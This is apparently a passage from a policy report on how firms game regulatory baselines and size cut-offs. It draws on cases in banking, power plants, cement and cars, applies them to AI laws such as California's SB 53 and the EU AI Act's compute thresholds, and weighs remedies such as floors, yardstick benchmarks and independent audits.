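Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could keep using standard risk weights set by regulators or, with its supervisor's approval, calculate the weights with its own models. If the standard rule requires €8 of capital for a €100 loan and the bank's model gives the loan half the standard risk weight, the bank needs only €4. The bank's own estimate of the chance of default becomes the baseline for its capital requirement.

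*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that German banks systematically underreported risk under this system. The underreporting could be detected because banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the paper could compare loans under models with loans under standard weights. An earlier version reported that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the models had predicted. Loans made under the models had lower risk weights but higher losses.

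Some of this could be honest error, since the financial crisis began soon after the models came into use and few banks had predicted it. But the underreporting was greater at banks that gained more from it, which honest error wouldn't explain. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the risk even if the models didn't reflect it.

The system also benefited large banks, which could afford to build models, at the expense of smaller banks that kept the standard weights.

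In 2017 the Basel Committee, the international body that writes these rules, agreed on an *output floor*. A bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital, can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. A bank whose loans need €8 billion of capital under the standard weights must hold at least €5.8 billion, even if its own models give €4 billion. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from an optimistic model, but the bank can still cut its requirement by up to 27.5 percent. The European Union is phasing the floor in between 2025 and 2030.

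Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favor simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets that ignores risk. They also find that banks have less room for discretion when they are more distant from their supervisors. Regulators originally allowed models because a simple ratio requires the same capital for a safe loan and a risky one, which gives a bank reason to make the risky one, since it pays more.

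### Old power plants and the choice of baseline years

If the law lets a firm choose its baseline, the firm can manipulate it without falsifying anything. Under New Source Review, a permit programme in the US Clean Air Act, new power plants had to install expensive pollution controls, but existing plants were exempt until they made a "major modification" that significantly increased their emissions. Whether emissions have increased depends on which years they are compared with, normally the two years before the change.

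In 2002 the Environmental Protection Agency let most industries choose any two consecutive years from the previous ten as the baseline for deciding whether an upgrade would increase emissions. Power plants could choose any two from the previous five. Suppose a factory emitted 10,000 tons a year eight years ago, emits 6,000 now, and will emit 9,000 after an upgrade. Compared with the last two years, that is an increase of 3,000 tons and the factory needs new controls, but compared with its dirtiest years it is a decrease of 1,000 tons and the factory can leave its old equipment in place. The agency argued that emissions rise and fall with the business cycle, so a factory shouldn't face a stricter test because it upgrades after a recession. That argument is reasonable, but the longer window clearly helps any plant whose emissions have fallen.

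Exemptions for old plants also give owners a reason to keep those plants running instead of replacing them, and to describe large repairs as routine maintenance, which doesn't count as a modification. In the late 1990s, government investigators examined utilities' records of past projects, and in 1999 the government sued several companies over such repairs.

In *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2012), James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram found some evidence that the coal plants with most to lose cut their capital spending once enforcement became stricter, but no clear effect on their fuel efficiency or emissions. The threat of losing an easy baseline therefore seems to have discouraged investment, but the measurable harm was smaller than critics of the programme had feared. The study examined stricter enforcement at existing plants, so it can't show how many dirty plants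 would have closed earlier without the exemption.

### Negotiated targets in British industry

In 2001 the United Kingdom introduced a tax on business energy use, the Climate Change Levy. Firms in energy-intensive industries could get an 80 percent discount by signing a Climate Change Agreement, in which they promised to meet a target for energy use or emissions. Trade associations negotiated the targets with the government, and base years differed between industries. Many of these years were before the tax began, so firms could count savings they had already made.

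In the first period, firms reported savings of more than twice what the agreements required, although a fall in steel production accounted for part of the savings. The wide margin suggests the targets were lenient, but it could also mean the firms worked unusually hard.

Ralf Martin, Laure de Preux and Ulrich Wagner tested this in *The Impact of a Carbon Tax on Manufacturing* (2014) by comparing factories in the agreements with factories that paid the full tax. Firms that expected an easy target would have been keener to join, which could distort a simple comparison, so the researchers used the eligibility rules, which depended on whether a factory carried out certain polluting processes. Paying the full tax cut a factory's electricity use by roughly a fifth compared with having an agreement, and had no detectable effect on jobs or closures.

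The negotiated targets were thus much weaker than the tax they replaced, but this doesn't prove that firms misled anyone. A government may knowingly accept easy targets to protect its steelmakers, and firms know more than officials about how cheaply they can save energy. When the government renewed the scheme in 2013, it generally used 2008 as a common base year, which gave industries less room to choose a favorable one.

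### Conditions that favor manipulation

In these cases, firms knew in advance how the regulator would measure them, they supplied the data themselves, the baseline covered a short period, and a lot of money depended on the result.

| Case | Advance notice | Source of the data | Baseline period | What firms stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England electricity | Yes | Meters | Five business days | $2.8 million for one mill |
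| HFC-23, UN scheme | For the last year or so | Factories, with auditors | Several years, up to 2004 | Credits that could be worth more than the product |
| German banks | Yes | The banks' own models | Several years of loan records | Lower capital requirements |
| New Source Review | Yes | Emissions records and the plant's own forecasts | Two years, often of the plant's choice | Avoiding expensive controls |
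| UK agreements | Yes | Firms and trade associations | Usually one year | 80 percent off a tax |

High stakes are the only condition present in every case without qualification. The New England mills could change what the meters recorded for a week without falsifying any data, and the banks did not need a short baseline period because they controlled the model. A regulator that removes one condition may therefore find that firms can still game the baseline using the others. The nitric acid case suggests that even high stakes do limited harm if the regulator can compare a firm's figures with an independent standard.

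AI developers supply most of the data about their own safety. They usually run the tests, choose which results to publish, and judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In this respect they most resemble the German banks. Researchers could check the banks' predictions within a few years by seeing which loans defaulted, but nobody can check a developer's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe this way.

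Developers also have advance notice, because legislators debate AI bills in public for months and a company knows when it will test its own models. The measurement period is often short, since much of the testing happens shortly before a release. A developer that wanted to show a low marginal risk could give the control group in a trial unusually good tools and training, so that the model appears to add little. This would raise the baseline just before the comparison, as the stadium lights did. A developer could also test a model with safeguards it didn't intend to keep for ordinary customers, much as Enerwise made two generators work together for an hour.

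AI developers have a much weaker incentive to game a baseline than Rumford had, because SB 53's penalties are small for a large developer and no AI law pays companies according to a measured baseline. But a finding that a model is too dangerous can delay its release, which may cost a company far more than a fine. The incentive would grow considerably if a future law based requirements on developers' measured practice.

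Safety practice is also harder to measure than gas or electricity use, so if a developer weakens its practice during a baseline period, investigators may have no equivalent of a meter reading from which to reconstruct what it did. Lincoln's defense that nobody had defined normal operation would also be more convincing from an AI company, because its practices change with every model.

AI regulators would, however, have far fewer firms to watch. The British agreements covered thousands of sites, whereas only a dozen companies had published AI safety frameworks by the end of 2025. A regulator could examine each company closely and keep inspectors there between tests. It would need to, because a dozen firms are too few for the kind of statistical comparison that exposed the German banks. It would also depend more on chance witnesses like those in Baltimore, and in AI these would mostly be the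 developers' employees.

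## Cut-offs between tiers and the incentive to stay below them

A firm can also lighten its duties without touching its baseline. If a rule sorts firms into tiers, the firm can stay in the tier with fewer duties. The line between two tiers is a *cut-off*, such as a number of employees or an amount of computing. A firm just above the line has to carry out duties that a nearly identical firm just below it escapes, so a firm close to the line may do better to stop short:

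stay below if: cost of the added duties > value of crossing

Suppose duties costing $5 million begin at 10^25 training operations, and a developer plans to use 1.1 × 10^25 on its next model. If the last tenth of the training would add only $2 million to its profits, the developer would earn $3 million more by stopping at 0.99 × 10^25. A developer planning 10^27 operations would have to give up 99 percent of its training to avoid the same duties, so it would exceed the threshold and accept them.

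A cut-off therefore changes the behavior only of firms near it. Economists look for *bunching*, an unusually large number of firms just on the favorable side of the cut-off and a gap on the other side. Nobody appears to have looked for bunching among AI developers, but there are good studies of other industries.

### Factories, firms and cars

Many French labor laws apply once a firm reaches 50 employees. For example, it must then set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and share profits with its staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. They estimated that the cost of the laws to firms with 50 or more employees was equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor.

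The cost to the economy was larger than this suggests, partly because productive firms stayed too small. The main estimate is 3.4 percent of GDP, but it falls to 1.3 percent if wages can fall freely. The bunching below the cut-off is much more certain than either estimate, although some firms may have understated their headcount instead of hiring fewer workers.

European cement plants had the opposite incentive, to stay above a cut-off. Under the EU's emissions trading system, plants received free permits to emit carbon dioxide, based on their past output. From 2013, a plant lost half its free permits if its output the previous year had fallen below half the historical level, with further cuts at 25 and 10 percent. Suppose a plant receives 700,000 permits worth €7 each and has enough orders to run at 48 percent. By running at 50 percent instead, it keeps €2.45 million worth of permits it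 would otherwise lose, so it could still come out ahead if it sold the extra output at a loss.

*EU ETS, Free Allocations, and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) covers 246 plants. It estimates that in 2012 the cut-offs led plants to produce an extra 5.8 million tonnes of clinker, the main ingredient of cement. This was about 5 percent of EU output, and making it released 5.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Plants responded most where demand was weakest, especially in Spain and Greece. The cut-offs still partly achieved their purpose, reducing excess permits by 6.4 million compared with having no cut-offs.

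Japan's fuel economy rules, part of the Top Runner programme, set easier targets for heavier cars. The target drops in steps, so a manufacturer whose car is slightly too light for the next weight class can add weight and get an easier target. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), Ito and Sallee found that manufacturers had added weight to about 10 percent of cars, by about 110 kilograms on average. Cars clustered just above the weight boundaries, and when the government changed the boundaries, the clusters moved with them, which is hard to explain unless manufacturers were responding to the cut-offs. The added weight made the cars burn more fuel, which the rules were meant to reduce, and made them more dangerous to other people in a crash.

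The Japanese case is the closest to AI. Regulators there cared about fuel use but based the strictness of the standard on weight, so manufacturers changed the weight. AI regulators similarly care about danger but assign the heaviest duties according to computing power and revenue. A French firm that stops at 49 employees gives up some production, whereas a developer that cuts its training compute by a tenth may end up with almost the same model and fewer safeguards.

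### The cut-offs in AI rules

The main AI cut-offs use training computation, revenue or the size of a modification.

| Rule | Cut-off | What a developer could change to stay below |
|---|---|---|
| California, frontier developer | More than 10^26 training operations | Train less, or rely on methods that may not count as training |
| California, large frontier developer | Also more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Delay sales, or sell through a company outside its control |
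| New York, large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same |
| EU, model presumed to pose systemic risk | More than 10^25 training operations | Train less, or use methods that the guidelines leave out of the count |
| EU, company that modifies another's model | More than a third of the original model's training computation | Use less training, or start from a model trained on more data |

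#### California and New York

California's count of training compute is fairly broad. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, it includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by stopping the main run at 0.9 × 10^26 and doing the rest as fine-tuning. The definition doesn't mention computing used to generate artificial training data, or to train a larger model whose abilities the developer then copies into a smaller one. The definition also applies from the start of training if the developer intends to pass 10^26, so a developer can't wait until the model is finished to find out whether it has duties.

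The revenue test adds together all companies under common control, so a developer can't avoid the heavier duties by splitting into two firms with $300 million each. But a company at $490 million in December could still put off those duties for a year by waiting until January to sign a large contract.

Doing more than that would rarely be worthwhile. Suppose the extra duties cost $3 million a year and the developer keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of revenue. Another $15 million in sales would pay for the duties, so only a developer that would otherwise earn between $500 million and $515 million gains by keeping its revenue below $500 million. A company growing from $400 million to $800 million in a year passes through that range in about two weeks.

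New York's test, also $500 million according to The Paypers, has the same narrow range. More seriously, a revenue test can miss companies that aren't trying to avoid it. A laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a model as powerful as any on the market, but have no revenue because it sells nothing. In California it would have only the lighter duties of a frontier developer, which don't include publishing a safety framework.

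#### The EU's 10^25 operations

Passing the EU cut-off, by contrast, creates only a presumption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a model poses *systemic risk*, which its developer must assess and reduce, if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the cut-off or learning that it will.

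The developer can then argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. The 10^25 threshold is fixed, but this argument depends on how the model compares with competitors' models, since the Commission doesn't treat the "most advanced" level as fixed. The argument gets stronger as competitors pull ahead, even if the developer's model becomes no safer. The developer can't use its safeguards as an argument, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if it is as capable or has as much impact as the most advanced ones, so a developer that stops at 0.99 × 10^25 can't be sure it will avoid designation.

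The counting rules leave some room. Developers must include the computing used to generate private artificial data, even for samples they throw away. They need not include:

- the computing used to generate artificial data that anyone can access;
- safety tests and other evaluations;
- failed experiments whose results they discard;
- the training of a larger "parent" model in *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from the parent's outputs.

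Leaving safety tests out of the compute count is sensible, because otherwise a developer near the cut-off would have a reason to test less. The distillation exclusion is easier to exploit. A company could train a parent model with 6 × 10^25 operations and distil it into a smaller model with 0.8 × 10^25, which would fall below the cut-off. If the company also sold the parent in the EU, it would have the full duties for that model, but the position is less clear if it keeps the parent in-house. The guidelines treat a model as on the market when a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product, and lawyers could argue over whether distillation is such a process.

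Estimates also need only be accurate to within 30 percent, in the developer's best judgment. A developer could honestly report 0.95 × 10^25 operations when the true figure was 1.2 × 10^25. The margin is reasonable because developers have to estimate before training starts. But a company that wants a low estimate can choose assumptions that produce one, as the German banks seem to have done with their risk models.

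The AI Act also has a cut-off based on release date. Developers that put a model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to bring it into compliance. The Commission counts everything a developer later builds on the same large training run as the same model, so a company that released a model in July 2025 could keep improving it for two years under the later deadline, somewhat like the old American power plants that avoided new pollution controls. This gave developers a reason to release early, although companies competing for customers had many other reasons.

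#### The one-third test for modified models

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The Commission treats such a company as the developer of a new model if the further training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This cut-off is relative, with the original model as the baseline.

It sounds as if a company could get around the test by starting from a bigger model, but for ordinary training that doesn't work. The guidelines approximate training computation for a common type of language model as:

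computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × amount of training data

Parameters are the learned numbers inside the model. If the company retrains the whole model, the number of parameters is the same before and after, so it cancels out:

(6 × parameters × new data) ÷ (6 × parameters × original data) = new data ÷ original data

The company crosses the line when it trains on more than a third as much data as the original developer did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), the limit is 5 trillion, whatever the model's size. The Commission chose a relative test to treat large and small models alike. A company could still raise this limit by choosing a model trained on more data. On a plain reading, two unrelated companies could also each add 30 percent in turn without either crossing the line.

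A company often doesn't know how much computing went into the original model. If it can't find out or estimate the figure, and the original poses systemic risk, the cut-off becomes a third of 10^25 operations. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, that is a sixth of the usual cut-off. The company therefore has a good reason to produce an estimate, and to favour a high one, because a higher estimate raises the cut-off.

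### Has any developer stayed below on purpose?

There appears to be no public evidence that a developer has cut a training run, delayed revenue or limited a modification to avoid one of these cut-offs. The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications might meet the one-third test at that point. This is weak evidence of avoidance, because most companies that adapt a model need far less training than the test's threshold.

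The 10^25 line doesn't seem to have acted as a ceiling. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. This fits the condition at the start of the section, since a developer competing at the frontier loses far more by staying below the line than it would spend on the duties. The decision is closer for a smaller developer with a model near the line, and the forecast doesn't show how many such developers have stayed below it.

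Bunching would also be hard to detect. The French study could count thousands of firms by their exact number of employees, but only a few dozen AI models are near the EU cut-off, and developers often keep their training computation secret. If estimates of that computation were off by 30 percent, models bunched at 0.99 × 10^25 would appear on both sides of the cut-off.

Firms and governments can also try to change the cut-off itself. France and Germany pushed the Commission to raise it to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it, because the technology had advanced, so a request for a higher cut-off isn't proof of avoidance. The Commission can change the number without new legislation but, as of April 2026, had not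 committed to doing so. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act did not change the timetable for the largest models' systemic-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

#### Ordinary technical change

Developers increasingly improve results by letting a model work longer on each question, which takes more computing when people use the model but no extra computing during training. A model trained with 0.8 × 10^25 operations might therefore match an older one trained with several times as many. Developers also distill large models into small ones because they are cheaper to run. They would do both without any law.

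If a developer were avoiding the rule, its training runs should stop just below 10^25 FLOP, and it should have changed its plans around the time the duties were announced or took effect. A developer that chose run sizes for technical reasons would have runs on both sides of the cut-off and would train the same way in countries without one. An email in which an executive asked for a smaller run to escape the duties would prove avoidance, but outsiders are unlikely to see one.

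A company's motive matters for deciding whether to punish it, but much less for safety, because whatever the motive, a dangerous model can end up below the threshold that lawmakers set to catch it. The Commission calls training computation an imperfect proxy for capability and says its approach may change.

### Capability thresholds that developers declare themselves

A capability threshold in a company's safety framework is also a cut-off, because stronger safeguards apply once a model reaches it. The developer runs the tests, interprets them and announces the result, so it can stay below the threshold by reaching a different conclusion about the same model, whereas staying below 10^25 operations requires training a smaller one.

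Anthropic has conceded that its old policy gave it a reason to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. Williams and Freund report this as one of the company's justifications for version 3. The pressure, which Karnofsky described, could have given the public a misleading picture of the risk. Companies rarely volunteer that their safety policies distorted their judgment, which makes the admission more credible. But Anthropic was also explaining why it had dropped a demanding promise, and the admission helped it do that.

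In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. The company called this a "precautionary and provisional action", taken because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

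The two accounts are compatible if the incentive to stay below a threshold depends on how burdensome the requirements above it are. The ASL-3 safeguards were expensive and annoyed some customers, but Anthropic could adopt them and continue to develop and sell its models. The next level was widely understood to require security against state-backed hackers, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without something close to a pause. A company unsure whether it has crossed a threshold may well accept an expensive filter but look hard for reasons to avoid a pause. The ASL-3 decision alone can't establish how Anthropic would have behaved at the higher threshold, and that behavior can no longer be observed because Anthropic has replaced the policy.

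The amount of proof required also matters. Suppose testers think there is a 40 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The company must add safeguards if the rule requires them unless that chance is below 5 percent, but not if the rule requires them only when it is above 95 percent. The stricter rule gives a company with weak tests a reason to improve them, because it must pay for safeguards while it remains uncertain, whereas under the looser rule weak tests save it money. OpenAI applied something like the stricter rule to GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability and the looser one to its autonomy.

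A developer can also remove or redraw a cut-off that it set itself. Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund note that version 3 merged this threshold into the higher one for doubling the pace of AI progress. As a result, a model that could replace an entry-level researcher but not double the pace of progress no longer crosses any threshold.

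Avoiding a cut-off isn't always harmful. Under version 3, an outside party must review the risk report on a "highly capable" model if Anthropic decides that it has "significantly redacted" the published version. A company that wanted to avoid the review could publish more of the report, which would benefit everyone else, or it could decide that its redactions weren't significant.

### Steps and gradual scales

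The obvious remedy for bunching is to make duties grow gradually with model size instead of jumping at a cut-off. Suppose a rule requires 500 hours of outside testing for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer planning to use 1.05 × 10^25 can avoid all 500 hours by cutting its training run to 0.99 × 10^25. If the rule instead required 50 hours for every 10^24 operations, the same cut would only reduce the testing from 525 hours to 495, and hardly any developer would shrink a model to save 30 hours.

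The cement study supports this approach. Branger and colleagues estimated that if the EU had allocated free permits in proportion to actual output, excess permits would have fallen by a further 40 million, or 29 percent of the cement industry's free permits. A plant would then have had no special reason to reach 50 percent.

But a slope spreads the incentive out instead of removing it. If permits are proportional to output, each extra tonne of clinker brings a plant more permits, so every plant has a slight reason to produce more. If Japan's fuel-economy targets fell smoothly with weight, cars would no longer bunch at particular weights, but each added kilogram would still give the manufacturer a slightly easier target. Smaller steps don't solve the problem either. Japan had many weight classes, and cars still bunched at the boundaries between them.

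Gradual scales are also harder to enforce. With a single cut-off, the regulator needs an accurate compute figure only for models near it. A model that used about 10^26 operations is far above the EU cut-off whether the true number is 0.7 or 1.3 × 10^26. On the testing scale above, that same uncertainty means the requirement could be anywhere from 3,500 to 6,500 hours. Every developer would have a reason to dispute its figure every year, and an outsider checking whether a company had done enough testing would first have to work out how much was required.

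Many duties in AI law can't be imposed by degrees. A developer either publishes a safety framework or doesn't, and it can't protect only some of its whistleblowers. A sliding scale suits requirements that vary in amount, such as hours of testing, the frequency of inspections or the size of a fine. A scale that starts at zero would reach thousands of small developers who now have no duties, and one that starts higher needs its own cut-off, although crossing it would add very little burden at first.

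California seems likely to keep its cut-offs. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, it must by law consider how easily a company can work out whether the rules apply, how early it can know, and whether outsiders can check. A single number does better than a sliding scale on all three, even if a few companies end up just below it.

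## Rule designs that make baselines harder to game

Gradual scales give a developer less reason to stop just below a cut-off, but they don't keep it from getting an easier baseline. In the earlier example, developers A, B and C score 80, 50 and 20 for safety practice, and each point between 50 and 80 costs $3 million. Suppose B gets the regulator to record its score as 40 instead of 50.

| Rule | B's requirement with 50 on record | With 40 on record | What B saves on improvements |
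|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on own score | 60 | 48 | $30 million |
| Close 20% of the gap to 100 | 60 | 52 | $24 million |
| Peer average | 50 | 47 | Nothing, since it already scores 50 |
| Best performer's level | 80 | 80 | Nothing |

Under the own-score formula, B's new requirement is lower than what it already does, so a rule meant to make B improve by a fifth lets it get slightly worse. Under the peer average, C gains the most. Its target also falls to 47, which saves it about $3.3 million, although it did nothing dishonest.

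B can get a 40 on record in two ways. It can stay at 50 and report 40, or it can actually cut its practice while the regulator is measuring and restore it afterward, as the Maine paper mills did with their generators. Some remedies work against only one of these methods.

### An absolute floor

A floor limits what a developer gains from a low baseline, however it got one, but only if the floor is higher than the requirement the formula would otherwise set. B's requirement under the own-score formula is 48, so a floor of 40 has no effect, while a floor of 55 raises the requirement to 55 and cuts B's saving from $30 million to $15 million. The output floor for banks similarly caps the benefit of an optimistic risk model without anyone having to prove the model wrong.

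Anterola, Ball and colleagues warn in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that AI companies could race to the bottom without common minimum thresholds. They derive thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons from expected harm (roughly, each outcome's probability times its severity). For automated AI research they use the observed rate of AI progress instead, so their proposal still relies on a baseline for one of its three risks.

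The main difficulty is choosing where to set the floor. If it is too high, it shuts out developers whose models pose little danger. If it is too low, it may do nothing, and in some circumstances it can make products less safe than having no floor.

### How a weak minimum can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), shows how this could happen when two companies contribute to one product. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it, for example into a medical assistant. Both can spend money on safety, and a safer product earns more revenue, which they share.

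An example with the same formulas as the simplest version of the model shows the mechanism. Let *g* be the safety the generalist adds and *d* the safety the specialist adds. Each unit of safety brings in $4 million, which the two split equally, and costs rise with the square of the effort. In millions of dollars:

generalist's profit = 2(*g* + *d*) − *g*²

specialist's profit = 2(*g* + *d*) − *d*²

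Without regulation, each company adds one unit of safety. The product has a safety level of 2, and each company earns $3 million.

Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist's finished product to reach 1.8, which is below its current level of 2. The generalist can then stop spending on safety, knowing that the specialist will have to bring the product up to 1.8 alone. The generalist's profit rises to $3.6 million, the specialist's falls to $0.36 million, and the product ends up less safe than before the rule.

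In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 backfires. Below 1.5, the generalist earns more by continuing to invest. Slightly above 2, the product becomes safer, but the generalist contributes only enough to keep the specialist from giving up, and the specialist earns nothing.

Setting minimums for both companies works much better. Suppose the regulator requires the generalist to add at least 1.2 units and the finished product to reach 2.4. Each company then adds 1.2 and earns $3.36 million, more than without regulation. Both had been spending too little, because a company that pays for a unit of safety gets only half the revenue from it. The rule makes both spend more, and each profits from the other's spending.

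In the full model, the regulator announces the minimums, and then the companies bargain over how to split the revenue. A second version adds performance alongside safety. In one numerical example with three specialists, setting a minimum only for the specialists made the product less safe in two of the three fields. Adding a minimum for the generalist prevented this.

These results are about an imagined market in which penalties are strict enough that everyone complies, everyone can observe exactly how safe the product is, and safer products earn more money. The backfiring effect also requires that the generalist would have invested in safety without the rule and that the specialist would have made a profit. The assumption about revenue is doubtful for catastrophic risks, because customers may pay little extra to protect strangers from a biological attack. If the generalist spends nothing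 on such protection to begin with, the rule can't cause it to spend less.

California's SB 53 doesn't have this flaw because it applies to the companies that train frontier models, but a law that regulated only hospitals' and employers' use of AI could have it.

### Baseline years that are already over

If a regulator announces in 2027 that it will use developers' 2025 practice as the baseline, B can no longer cut its 2025 testing. Its requirement under the own-score formula stays at 60 even if its score drops to 40 after the announcement. Alberta also chose baseline years that had already passed, while the United Nations' HFC-23 scheme left refrigerant factories time to inflate their figures.

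B might still misreport what it did in 2025, and an inspector can't go back to check. Some AI records would be hard to falsify, because outsiders have copies of published frameworks and test results, and California requires large developers to keep their unredacted frameworks for five years. Hours of internal testing and spending on security are easier to misstate.

The surprise also works only once, because after the first such rule developers know that any year could become a baseline. Suppose a company thinks there is a one in four chance that the regulator will use this year, and each extra point of practice would then cost it $3 million. Each point has an expected cost of $750,000. The incentive to hold back is weaker than in the ratchet model, but it applies every year.

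A baseline taken from a past year goes out of date quickly in AI, and the regulator needs a separate rule for companies founded after that year.

### A ban on falling back

A regulator could instead forbid developers to fall below a level they have already reached. If B scored 50 last year, cutting its practice to 40 while the regulator measures the baseline would be a violation. But the ban depends on an accurate starting record, because if B's first recorded score is a falsely low 40, B only has to stay at or above 40.

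A ban on falling back can also discourage developers from trying new safeguards. Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year and has a 30 percent chance of working. If it works, it is worth $5 million a year to the developer. The developer is planning five years ahead and will know after one year whether the filter works.

- If the developer can drop a filter that fails, it expects to gain $3.1 million by trying it (0.3 × $15 million − 0.7 × $2 million).
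- If it must keep the filter for all five years, it expects to lose $2.5 million (0.3 × $15 million − 0.7 × $10 million).

A ban on withdrawing safeguards can discourage a developer from trying a new one, such as a filter, that might not work. A sensible ban would therefore let developers replace or withdraw safeguards that don't work. But then somebody has to judge whether a replacement is as good, and a developer that only wants to save money will claim that it is.

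American water law is a partial precedent. Since 1987 the Clean Water Act has generally barred regulators from renewing a discharge permit with weaker limits. One exception covers a plant that installed the required equipment and ran it properly but still couldn't meet its limit. Its new permit can reflect the level it achieved. An AI regulator could make a similar exception for a developer that honestly tried a safeguard and can show it failed.

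The water rule also restricts changes to the permit and doesn't automatically tighten the limit for a plant that does better than its permit requires, so a plant has less reason to hide good performance than it would under a ban based on its best year. Nobody appears to have tried a ban on backsliding with AI developers, so there is no direct evidence of how they would respond. If the ban covered published commitments, developers would probably promise less in their first framework, since they could never take a promise back.

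### Benchmarks taken from other firms

B couldn't lower its own target if the regulator calculated it only from A and C. The economist Andrei Shleifer analyzed this idea in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), using local monopolies whose regulator doesn't know how cheaply they could operate. If the regulator sets each firm's price from the average costs of the *other* firms, a firm that cuts its own costs keeps the savings, because its costs have no effect on its price. When the firms are identical, each has reason to cut costs to the efficient level.

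Leaving out each developer's own score produces strange targets when firms differ as much as A, B and C. A's target is 35, B's is 50 and C's is 65, so the best performer gets the easiest target. C would have to spend $75 million and would no doubt complain that its situation is different. Under Shleifer's scheme, the regulator can adjust for differences it can observe, but must otherwise ignore such complaints and be prepared to let a firm fail. For AI, that could mean losing a developer whose models were not very dangerous.

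If B gets a 40 on record, A's target falls to 30 and C's to 60, but B's own stays at 50, so B gains nothing by acting alone. But if all three developers understate their scores by 10 points, every target falls by 10. Three companies could coordinate like this, perhaps without an explicit agreement, whereas thousands of hospitals couldn't. Comparison needs enough firms, which is why, when water companies in England and Wales merge, the competition authority has to consider whether this would harm the water regulator's ability to compare companies.

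A best-performer rule also stops B from gaming its target, because B can't influence A's score of 80. If A's own score falls to 70, the requirement falls to 70 for everyone, but A may not want this, since an 80-point standard costs A nothing while B must spend $90 million and C $120 million to meet it.

### Credit for early action

Under the own-score formula, A has to reach 96 because it did well before anyone required it to. A regulator could reduce this penalty by giving credit for past improvements. Suppose every point above 50 takes half a point off next year's requirement. A is 30 points above 50, so its requirement falls from 96 to 81, and its bill falls from $160 million to $10 million.

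The credit gives developers less reason to postpone safeguards until the regulator has measured the baseline. It also makes underreporting less attractive for a developer above 50, since each point it hides lowers its requirement by 1.2 points but also reduces its credit by half a point.

The drawback is that the regulator gets less new improvement, a total of 15 points instead of 30 in this example. Companies will also get some credit for things they would have done anyway, as probably happened in the British climate agreements.

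Companies can also game credits by exaggerating how badly they started out, so that they seem to have improved more. In 1990, the US Congress offered factories six extra years to meet a toxic air pollution standard if they cut their emissions by 90 percent before the Environmental Protection Agency proposed the standard. To prevent this kind of gaming, Congress barred factories from using a base year in which their emissions had been artificially high.

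### Independent verification

If B reports 40 when its practice is at 50, a competent auditor can correct the figure, and the requirement returns to 60. But if B actually cuts its practice to 40 for the measured year, the auditor will confirm the 40, just as Lincoln Paper's electricity readings were accurate. Choosing baseline years that are already over prevents such cuts but not false reporting, so it works better combined with auditing than either does alone.

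Auditors also have an incentive to please the companies that choose and pay them. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with several hundred factories there. Normally, each factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

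An AI regulator could copy all of these changes, but rechecking would be harder. A second team can remeasure a chimney with the same instruments, but AI safety has few equivalents. Brundage (2026) concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that third-party audits in federal policy would rely on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist and will take years to develop. Rechecking may also be getting harder. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports mandatory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is becoming more difficult to understand why the models act as they do.

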